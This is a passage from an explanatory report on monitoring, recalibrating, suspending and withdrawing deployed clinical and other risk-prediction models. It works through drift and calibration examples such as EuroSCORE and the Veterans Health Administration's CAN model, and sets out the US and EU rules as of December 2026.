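Missing inputs are the easiest to check. Suppose the clinic's software treats a blank answer about hospital stays as "no". A 70-year-old who was in hospital last year should get a predicted risk of 21%, but with the answer missing the model returns 7.6%. That is below the clinic's 10% threshold, so the nurse does not call. The software can count blanks every day, and the clinic can make a limit on them a condition of use: "If more than 5% of a week's records lack this answer, the software shows no scores until the IT manager has checked the feed."

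Counting missing values does not detect altered ones. If a laboratory switches its glucose results from mg/dL to mmol/L, a normal reading of 99 becomes 5.5. The count of missing values would not change, but a range check would reject the 5.5. Neither check would detect a plausible value filed under the wrong patient.

To measure input drift, analysts often divide the change in an input's average by its standard deviation. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the average age rises from 60 to 62, the result is 0.1, a common warning level. A site needs about 1,570 patients in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, or about three months' worth if it scores 500 people a month. A model may also have dozens of inputs, and a site that tests 50 of them every month at the 5% significance level will get two or three false alarms a month on average.

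A model's scores weight its inputs, so a shift in an unimportant input barely changes them. The scores also determine how many people the model flags. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic. One hospital temporarily disabled its alerts, according to ACP Internist. More alerts mean more work for staff, but they don't prove that the model has become less accurate, because the patients may really have been sicker.

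Staff who dismiss alerts may have noticed a fault before any outcome is available. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score that produced 175,357 alerts at two Duke University hospitals, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If 14% of a model's alerts are correct, a nurse who ignores only the false ones will ignore 86% of alerts. A nurse who responds to a random 14% will also ignore 86%, but will miss about 86% of the flagged patients who needed help. The two can only be told apart by checking patient outcomes. A sudden rise in overrides is a better reason to investigate than the rate itself, though the cause may be a staff shortage.

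### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A well-calibrated model's own scores provide an estimate of its accuracy, since the average predicted risk of flagged patients should match their PPV. Suppose the clinic flags 250 of this year's 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 28%, and the other 750 average 3%. The expected number of admissions is 70 among the flagged patients and 22.5 among the rest:

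estimated PPV = 70/250 = 28%

estimated sensitivity = 70/(70 + 22.5) = 76%

The clinic can calculate these figures on the day it produces the scores, but they depend on the scores still being calibrated, which in practice means assuming no concept drift. If a vaccine has halved every patient's risk, the true PPV is 14%, but the estimate will still be 28%.

An analyst can instead use last year's patients, whose outcomes are known, and weight them to match this year's mix. If the share of over-80s has doubled, each over-80 from last year counts twice as much. This works even if the model is badly calibrated, but last year's data must include every kind of patient the clinic now sees. Like the first method, it also requires people with the same record to have the same risk as before, so both methods can estimate the effect of input drift but not detect concept drift. Deployers should treat the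 result as provisional until they can compare it with actual outcomes.

### Calibration and EuroSCORE

Heart surgery is a clear example of concept drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that compared EuroSCORE's predicted risks of death in hospital with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Observed over expected |
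|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the study | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

By the end of the study period, EuroSCORE predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the overprediction. Discrimination can remain stable in this situation because better care can lower everyone's risk without changing how patients rank.

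Monitoring the scores alone would have been misleading, because predicted risk rose while mortality fell. Patients were getting older, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. These changes in the patients (input drift) raised the predictions, while better care lowered the true risk (concept drift). *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found the same pattern from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, the average EuroSCORE rose from 7.9 to 10.6, but mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

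*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) points out that poor calibration affects the oversight of surgery as well as clinical decisions. At the end of the study, a unit with an average mix of patients and a mortality of 5% would have looked good compared with the predicted 7.6%, even though its patients were dying at nearly twice the usual rate.

EuroSCORE II replaced EuroSCORE because the original's calibration had progressively worsened. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, the new model appeared in 2012, and researchers have recently developed a third version. The original already overestimated mortality by more than a third at the start of the study, about a decade before it was replaced.

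Models other than EuroSCORE show this pattern too. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, fitted to data from 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. The c-statistic stayed around 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk, whether they used logistic regression or neural networks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) cites strong evidence that five machine-learning models of risk in UK cardiac surgery also got worse between 2012 and 2019.

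Comparing the total number of observed outcomes with the number expected can miss errors that cancel out. A model might overstate risk for younger people and understate it for older people but still get the total right, so a deployer should check calibration at different levels of risk and in different groups. Calibration also worsens when staff act on the predictions and prevent the outcome, as the previous section explained.

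### Whether early signals give useful warning

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared early signals with later performance in four clinical AI systems that each ran unchanged for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Kopanitsa measured calibration by its slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so the actual difference in risk between high-risk and low-risk patients is smaller than predicted.

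| What the system predicts | c-statistic at validation | First six months of use | Later | Slope at validation | First six months of use | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

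In the first two systems, calibration clearly worsened before discrimination did. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing, and in three it was also worse when data arrived later. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration, and neither did override rates in the two systems that recorded them. The input problems appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. Staff could see these problems immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses in the specialist clinics took two to eight weeks.

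This evidence should be treated with caution because outsiders cannot easily check it. Kopanitsa, the sole author, used restricted data and names neither the systems nor the healthcare organisation that ran them. Kopanitsa's employer, the Almazov Centre in St Petersburg, gave ethics approval, but Kopanitsa does not say whether the patients were treated there. Kopanitsa describes the paper as a "conceptual and methodological contribution" rather than a definitive evaluation of particular systems.

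The results also have other possible explanations. The four systems were each observed for at most 24 months, giving fewer than 100 monthly data points in total, and two things that both get worse over time will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Some of the apparent miscalibration may be due to staff successfully treating patients the systems flagged, which Kopanitsa did not model. The claim that calibration fails first does not fit the scan system very well, since that system's c-statistic had already dropped by 0.03 while its slope was still statistically compatible with 1. Counting missing and late inputs is still worthwhile because it takes few resources, but this study is not a reliable guide to how much warning a hospital will get.

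### The Veterans Health Administration study

Each week, the US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate the risk that each of more than five million veterans in primary care will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. CAN converts each probability into a rank from 0 to 99, and several offices treat a rank of 90 or more as high risk. This threshold always flags about 10% of the veterans, however healthy or ill the whole group is.

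Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. They applied the same version of the algorithm to each December's records and checked outcomes the following March. The agency trained that version on 2016 data and deployed it in January 2019, so the earliest results predate its use. The table combines their published figures with rates calculated from them.

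| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Hospitalised or died | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

Between the first and last years, the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Because the population was so large, this meant 18,288 more false positives than at the original rate. The increase looks smaller next to the total of about 470,000 false positives in the last year.

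The drop in PPV looks like a failure of the model, but simple arithmetic accounts for nearly all of it:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

For 2016, this gives 0.484 × 3.76%/10% = 18.2%. If sensitivity had stayed at exactly 48.4% while prevalence fell to 2.97%, the PPV would have been 0.484 × 2.97%/10% = 14.4%, almost the same as the 14.3% observed. CAN kept flagging a tenth of veterans when fewer of them were going to be hospitalised or die, so more of those flagged had to be false positives. The false positive rate would have risen to 8.8% for the same reason.

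Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs had shifted markedly, including telephone consultations, hospital admissions and several laboratory results. They refitted the model to the 2016 data without the inputs they associated with drift, but its performance drifted as much as before. This is partly because removing inputs cannot change how many veterans have the outcome. An alarm based on input drift would have gone off, but removing the affected inputs would not have solved the problem.

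The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and last years, so a check on average scores would have missed the change, and an estimate of the number of outcomes based on those scores would have been about a quarter too high. The c-statistic also stayed stable. The problem was visible in calibration, as observed outcomes fell from about 100% of the expected number to about 80%. Kolla and colleagues found the model miscalibrated among the veterans with the highest predicted risks.

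The study linked the drift mainly to the pandemic and found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. But the largest one-year drop in PPV, from 18.4% to 15.7%, was between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The outcome period for the December 2019 scores ran to March 2020, and most of it came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. None of the study's comparison periods isolates this drop. Something else, perhaps a change in how the records captured hospital stays, may have contributed.

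The drift also affected a measure of care quality that the agency tracks, the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who were false positives rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. A manager comparing the two years would therefore have been comparing different kinds of patient. The false positives could still have benefited from their visits, since palliative care can help people who are not hospitalised and do not die within 90 days.

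### How long detection takes

The Veterans Health Administration flags about half a million people in each round of scores. Suppose a single site flags 50 people a month and its PPV falls by the same amount, from 18.3% to 14.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flagged people it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.272/0.0016 ≈ 1,330

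That is nearly 27 months of flags before the fall in PPV and another 27 after it. If the site already knew the earlier PPV precisely, it would need about 14 months. Either way, it would have to wait three more months for the last outcomes.

Many organisations use a control chart instead. They plot a rate for each period and investigate if it crosses a limit, usually set three standard errors from the normal rate:

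limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 150 flagged people a quarter, the chart's limits are 18.3% ± 9.5 percentage points, or 8.8% and 27.8%. A PPV of 14.3% is well inside them, so the measured rate would fall below the lower limit in only about 3% of quarters, and the chart would take more than eight years on average to signal.

The chart is slow because it uses only one quarter's data at a time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. To detect this fall in PPV from 18.3% to 14.3%, the software would add 0.048 to a running total for each flagged person without the outcome and subtract 0.247 for each person with it, never letting the total go below zero. The total tends to drift down when the PPV is 18.3% and up when it is 14.3%. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 11 months to detect the fall, with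 a false alarm about once in 14 years. The site has to know its normal PPV and choose in advance what size of fall to look for.

Checking calibration can reveal a problem slightly sooner than checking only flagged people, because it uses outcomes from everyone the model scores. If a site scores 500 people a month and the number of outcomes drops to 80% of what the model predicts, the site has an 80% chance of detecting the drop within about ten months. However, it must collect outcomes for everyone, which is easy if its own records include them and hard if people go to other hospitals.

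Whether these delays matter depends on how much harm the undetected decline causes. A fall of 4 points gives this site two more needless flags a month, which may be tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call. Even the quarterly chart would almost certainly signal a serious failure, such as a fall in PPV to 5%, in the first quarter.

For a national organisation, by contrast, the chart can be too sensitive. With about 549,000 flagged veterans, the control limits are only 0.16 percentage points from the normal rate. The chart would have detected the fall as soon as the outcomes arrived, but it would also have signalled for the harmless rise from 18.3% to 18.7% in 2017. At that scale, managers should set the limit at the lowest PPV that makes the model worth using. If staff would accept five needless flags for each useful one, the PPV must be above 1/6, or 16.7%. The model met that standard for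 the scores of 2016 to 2018 but failed it from December 2019.

Pooling results from many sites speeds up detection, but it can hide a fault at one of them. A broken data feed at a single clinic would hardly affect the national PPV. Someone checking that clinic's own data would notice the missing inputs on the first day.

### How many deployers monitor

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after introducing it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey from 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI.

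| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| For all or most models | 58% |
| For some or a few models | 20% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The first two groups add up to 79% before rounding, which leaves about 3% of hospitals that reported doing none. The 18% who did not know may be more revealing, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, there may well be no one to receive a warning.

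The 79% probably overstates how many hospitals monitor continuously. The question combined "evaluation" with "monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once could answer yes. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded, although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that did and did not respond. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI and also less likely to report testing its accuracy and bias locally. Amusa and colleagues reviewed published accounts of models in use and found that few described ongoing monitoring.

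This is partly because monitoring is still an immature practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were only beginning to emerge. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, and how often to monitor and how much to automate remained open questions.

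Rao and colleagues also list obstacles common to all kinds of monitoring, including organisational incentives and resources, a shortage of suitable staff, and too little sharing of information about data, model components and incidents. Their report is mainly about generative AI, though they consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of AI. It records what experts find difficult and does not measure how often monitoring fails.

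Hospitals have a reason not to monitor PPV, because one that finds a fall has to investigate it and may lose a tool it has paid for. Cost is a particular difficulty for small sites. A hospital that flags 50 people a month would have to collect outcomes for most of a year to detect a fall like the one in the veterans' data. Such a hospital would do better to check its own input data daily, watch for large failures each quarter, and require the vendor by contract to pool outcomes from all its customers and report smaller changes.

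## Who can correct, restrict or withdraw a model

When monitoring shows that a model has got worse, the people responsible for it can respond in several ways, which the table lists from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Evidence needed | New risk | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate (adjust the predicted risks) | Enough recent outcomes to measure calibration | Lower risks may end treatment that was working | Developer, vendor or deployer |
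| Retrain (refit the weights) | Many recent outcomes, plus later ones for testing | New errors that earlier validation did not cover | Developer or vendor |
| Narrow the permitted use | Results for the group or decision in question | Excluded people may get worse decisions | Deployer, or vendor through its instructions |
| Suspend | Good reason to suspect serious harm | People lose useful predictions in the meantime | Deployer, or vendor if it can disable the software |
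| Withdraw | A fault that milder responses cannot fix | Staff return to a worse method or keep using old copies | Vendor, regulator, or deployer at its own site |

A nurse or caseworker can usually disregard an individual prediction but cannot change the model or switch it off for colleagues, so the last column does not include front-line staff.

### Recalibration

By the end of the study described in the previous section, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. The simplest correction adds the same constant to every patient's *s*, the total that a logistic model converts into a probability. Because *s* is the logarithm of the odds, the constant is roughly

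ln(0.028/0.972) − ln(0.076/0.924) = −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an *s* of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The correction lowers *s* to −2.44, which corresponds to a risk of about 8%.

This is an approximation because equal changes in *s* do not produce equal changes in risk. Suppose 90% of patients had a predicted risk of 4% and the other 10% had a predicted risk of 40%, which also averages 7.6%. Subtracting 1.05 would lower the average to 3.2%, so the analyst would need to subtract about 1.2 to reach 2.8%. The patient at 20% would then drop to 7%. In practice, software calculates the right constant from the individual records.

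Adding a constant corrects the level of the predictions without changing anyone's rank, so the c-statistic stays the same. If the predictions are also too extreme, the analyst can multiply *s* by a number between 0 and 1, which also doesn't change the ranking.

The precision of the correction depends mainly on the number of outcomes. With 100 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the constant would be roughly −1.25 to −0.85, which would put the corrected risk for the patient with a 20% prediction between 6.7% and 9.7%. With 20 deaths, the corrected risk would range from 5% to 12%, and a surgeon who treats 10% as high risk could not tell whether the patient was high risk.

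Recalibration can also cause patients to lose effective treatment. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%. It has 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. After treatment, 200 deteriorate, so an analyst concludes that the model overstates risk and recalibrates it to predict 20% for such patients. The next 1,000 fall below the threshold, so the hospital does not treat them, and 400 deteriorate. Before recalibrating, the analyst should check whether the outcome rate fell because of treatment that the predictions prompted.

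A deployer can recalibrate a proprietary model without seeing inside it, because the calculation needs only the predicted risks and the outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* for American banks notes that vendors might not share a model's code or data. It says banks should still compare the model's output with real outcomes, and can use the results to support adjusting the output.

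### Retraining and narrower use

Retraining re-estimates every weight from newer records. It can help when a model has begun to rank people badly, a problem recalibration cannot fix. The invented clinic's model has only three numbers to estimate (a constant and two weights), but many models have dozens, so retraining usually takes far more outcomes than recalibration. The developer also has to test the new version on other patients, since the published validation studies tested the old one. The update may remove a flag from a patient whose health hasn't changed, so staff need to know when it happens.

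Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that retrains a vendor's model may take on the vendor's legal duties if the retraining is a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An adjustment that the provider planned for would not count, so a hospital that expects to recalibrate a model should ask the vendor to include recalibration in the assessment.

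If a model works for some purposes or people, a deployer can restrict it to those. The hospital with the cost-based algorithm could have kept it for forecasting budgets, which it did well, and stopped using it to choose patients for extra care. The evidence for this restriction was the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score. A drop in the model's accuracy at predicting cost would have been irrelevant. The hospital would then have needed another way to choose patients and would have had to hide the score from doctors making that choice.

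### Suspension and withdrawal

Suspending a model takes less evidence than withdrawing it because the deployer can reverse the decision. How much less depends on what people lose while the model is off. When the clinic's model works, its net benefit is equivalent to 56 useful calls per 1,000 patients with no needless ones. Suppose the manager suspects a fault that would make it as harmful as it was at the general practice, a loss of 11 per 1,000. If the alternative is to call nobody, suspending the model is better only if the probability of the fault is above

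56/(56 + 11) = 84%

If the flags led to operations and the fault would cause a loss of 560 per 1,000, the figure would be 56/(56 + 560), or 9%. A manager could therefore reasonably let the phone calls continue during an investigation, but should stop the operations on a fairly weak suspicion of a fault.

A deployer can keep collecting evidence on a suspended model by running it without showing its predictions to staff, as in a silent trial. But patients still need decisions in the meantime. If, before the model was introduced, the nurse phoned everyone who had recently been in hospital, someone has to restart those calls on the day the model is suspended.

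Withdrawal is appropriate when no version or restricted use of the model is better than the alternative. The AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as stopping further supply of a system, and uses "recall" for taking it back from existing deployers or disabling it. If a vendor only stops selling a model, current customers can keep using it. Customers may also keep using an old version after a better one is released, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

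Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If it does not, regulators can step in. Under the law that amended the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can restrict most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or order their withdrawal or recall. If a national authority asks it to look into such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use these powers.

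### Use beyond the intended use

A model's use can spread in small steps. Suppose the clinic's nurse has a list of high-risk patients to phone. A manager with access to the list starts using it to estimate how many beds the local hospital will need, which does little harm. A year later, a colleague uses it to decide whose operation to postpone. Neither asks permission, because nobody at the clinic has the job of granting or refusing it. The nurse doesn't know about the new use, and the vendor may not either.

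The Federal Reserve's guidance states that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and it describes further analysis and a review of existing controls as sound practice. It also recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about a change. An analyst at the clinic who reports to the manager postponing operations may have the expertise but not the independence or the standing.

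Vendors can also encourage wider use. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by everything the provider says about it, including in instructions, promotional materials and sales materials. A sales brochure that recommends a model "for all patients" could therefore conflict with an age limit in the instructions. In the United States, the FDA controls the uses for which a manufacturer may market a device, but doctors can generally use a lawfully sold device for other purposes.

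Under the amended Act, when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" that are relevant to compliance. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That exception is fair to a developer who never agreed to the use, but a company that ignores the restriction may never learn about faults the developer has already found.

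A deployer can reduce the spread of scores to new uses by naming one person who must approve each new use and by showing scores only to staff with an approved task. The clinic's software could give the list only to the nurse. She could still forward it, but the manager would at least have to ask for it.

### Whether human reviewers catch bad predictions

Many rules rely on a person to reject predictions that the model should not have made. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

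The doctors who reviewed patients selected by the cost-based algorithm did little to correct its bias. Their review raised the share of Black patients above what a random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced, but only by about a tenth as much as choosing by predicted illness would have. Some patients may have declined to enrol, so this comparison does not measure the doctors' judgement alone.

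Agreement between a reviewer and a model is a poor measure of automation bias. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched the model's recommendation nearly as often when it was hidden as when it was visible, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the judge seeing it. Showing the recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's errors, so there is little sign that the judge followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones.

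Expertise may not be enough either. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, most expert analysts accepted their AI agent's choice of outcome measure. That experiment did not involve predictions about patients, though, and none of these three studies measured how often reviewers notice that a person is outside a model's limits.

Some limits are also much easier to see than others. A doctor can notice that a patient is twelve, but a body weight in the record looks the same whether a nurse measured it or the patient guessed it. A bias in the target may not be visible in any single case, because a doctor looking at one patient's score cannot see that equally ill patients from another group tend to score higher.

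Even a good reviewer will reject many sound predictions if bad ones are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 predictions are outside the model's limits, and a reviewer rejects 80% of these and 10% of the rest. The reviewer catches 16 bad predictions but also rejects 98 good ones, so only 14% of the rejections are justified. Software that enforces an age limit would catch every recorded violation without wrongly rejecting good predictions. Reviewers are more useful for problems that nobody has written a rule for.

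A deployer can test its reviewers before relying on them by adding invented cases to their queue in a training exercise. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 cases with known faults, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. Reviewers should not know which cases are invented, and should have no more time per case than they will have at work.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, arguing that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also expects the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot control how many cases a benefits office gives each reviewer per hour.

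### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires or recommends | Does it require a stopping rule fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer | Planned updates must meet performance requirements | Only for updates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | People must be able to override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk | No |
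| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Monitor performance under a written plan | No |
| US bank guidance | Bank | Recommends monitoring against the bank's own thresholds | No |

The FDA assesses a medical device for the intended use its manufacturer states. It had granted 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Some software for clinical decisions is not legally a device. To be excluded, the software must meet several criteria, one of which is that its maker does not intend it to process or analyse medical images (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

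A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes performance requirements for the changes. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new application for each update, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to make the changes exactly as planned.

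For example, a manufacturer might plan to refit its risk model each January and release the new version only if its c-statistic is at least 0.80 on later patients. If the new version scores 0.75, this rule stops the update, but hospitals go on using the old version, which may be worse.

The FDA has not finished its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after sale. It published a draft in January 2025, and Alshahrani still described it as a draft in November 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre said the centre planned to finalise it. The agency has also asked the public which performance measures and time periods to use for devices in clinical use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. A fixed limit for stopping a device would depend on the answers.

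The EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the areas with the earlier date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amending law also clarifies the scope of the Act's grace period.

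The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor without undue delay.

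This duty to suspend is stronger than anything in the American rules described here, because the deployer must suspend use once it has reason to suspect a risk. But Article 26 does not say how poor performance must be to count as such a reason. A hospital that checks its outcomes every month is more likely to find a reason than one that checks once a year, so careful monitoring could lead to more suspensions and paperwork, giving hospitals an incentive to monitor less. The duty to monitor limits this incentive only if the provider's instructions specify what to check and how often.

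The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. The template could include a space for limits at which use of the system would stop, although Article 72 does not require one. Gauci (2026) argues in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the AI Act's monitoring duties require more than available methods can do.

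The requirements for AI in products may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can limit some of the Act's duties in those areas. This could affect Article 14 for medical devices, but the Commission cannot use this power to limit Articles 26 and 72.

**US banks.** On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models, which dated from 2011. The law firm Davis Polk says examiners had long treated the old guidance as if it had the force of law. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.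 Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The revised guidance lets each bank set its own performance thresholds. If a model persistently breaches them, adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it "may be warranted". A bank that needs to use a model before validating it should consider limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so it offers little direct protection to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan. It also excludes generative AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

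### Writing a stopping rule

A deployer is better placed than a regulator to set a performance limit, because the right limit depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The deployer also has a reason to set the limit early, since a manager who has just paid for a model may find it easy to explain away a bad result, especially if the same manager decides what counts as bad.

The earlier sepsis rule, which required a PPV of at least 20%, could wrongly fail a model whose alerts led to treatment that prevented sepsis. A hospital could adapt the rule for a model already in use: "If fewer than 20% of the last 200 flagged patients had sepsis, the head of nursing hides the alerts for the next 200. If the PPV among those 200 is still below 20%, the alerts stay off until the vendor has corrected the model. Otherwise, the alerts return."

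Suppose the model's true PPV is 26%, but early treatment prevents a third of the cases, so the hospital measures a PPV of about 17% and hides the alerts. About 52 of the next 200 patients who would have been flagged develop sepsis, and the hospital restores the alerts. Only about 35 would have developed it with the alerts on, so hiding them leads to roughly 17 extra cases. Hiding alerts for only 50 patients would lead to about four. But with 50 patients, the measured PPV would stay below 20% by chance about 13% of the time, wrongly leaving a useful model switched off, compared with 2% of the time with 200 patients.

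## Risk scores in criminal justice, welfare and schools

A hospital can apply a stopping rule to its sepsis alerts because tests and notes soon show which patients had sepsis. Courts, benefit agencies and schools also use risk scores, but it is usually harder for them to learn whether a score was right. Sampson (2026) notes in *Marked by Time* that formal risk tools guide decisions about pretrial release and probation, and that criminal records inform decisions about sentencing, jobs, tenancies and occupational licences.

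### Why limits are harder to set than in medicine

The institution that acts on a prediction often also records the outcome. Police officers decide whom to arrest, so a model that predicts arrest partly predicts what the police will do. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but one has twice as many patrols and therefore more arrests. A model trained on arrest records will give that neighbourhood's residents higher scores, and later arrests will seem to confirm those scores.

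Arrests may also change the people involved. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes research in which adolescents' antisocial attitudes and behaviour increased after each arrest or conviction. Risk tools use some of these traits to predict rearrest, so an early arrest can raise a later score by changing the person's traits as well as by adding to their criminal record. If a court detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the selective labels problem also applies.

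People have little chance to refuse a risk score in these settings. A defendant cannot choose another court the way a patient can usually turn down a treatment or see another doctor. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, treat choice as a matter of degree. They argue that pretrial detention decisions need more scrutiny than hiring decisions because a single authority makes them, whereas job applicants can usually try several employers with different criteria.

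Errors are also hard to correct. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems and found that none seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision. For example, incorrect criminal histories have produced wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants cannot change or challenge the information the tool uses. Hospital records contain errors too, but doctors and patients both want to find them, while an agency reclaiming money has less reason to look.

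### How predictable life outcomes are

Many of the outcomes that matter to courts and schools are hard to predict even with unusually rich data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. They had data from a 15-year study of 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features. The organisers scored each entry with

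R² = 1 − (model's total squared error)/(total squared error from guessing the average)

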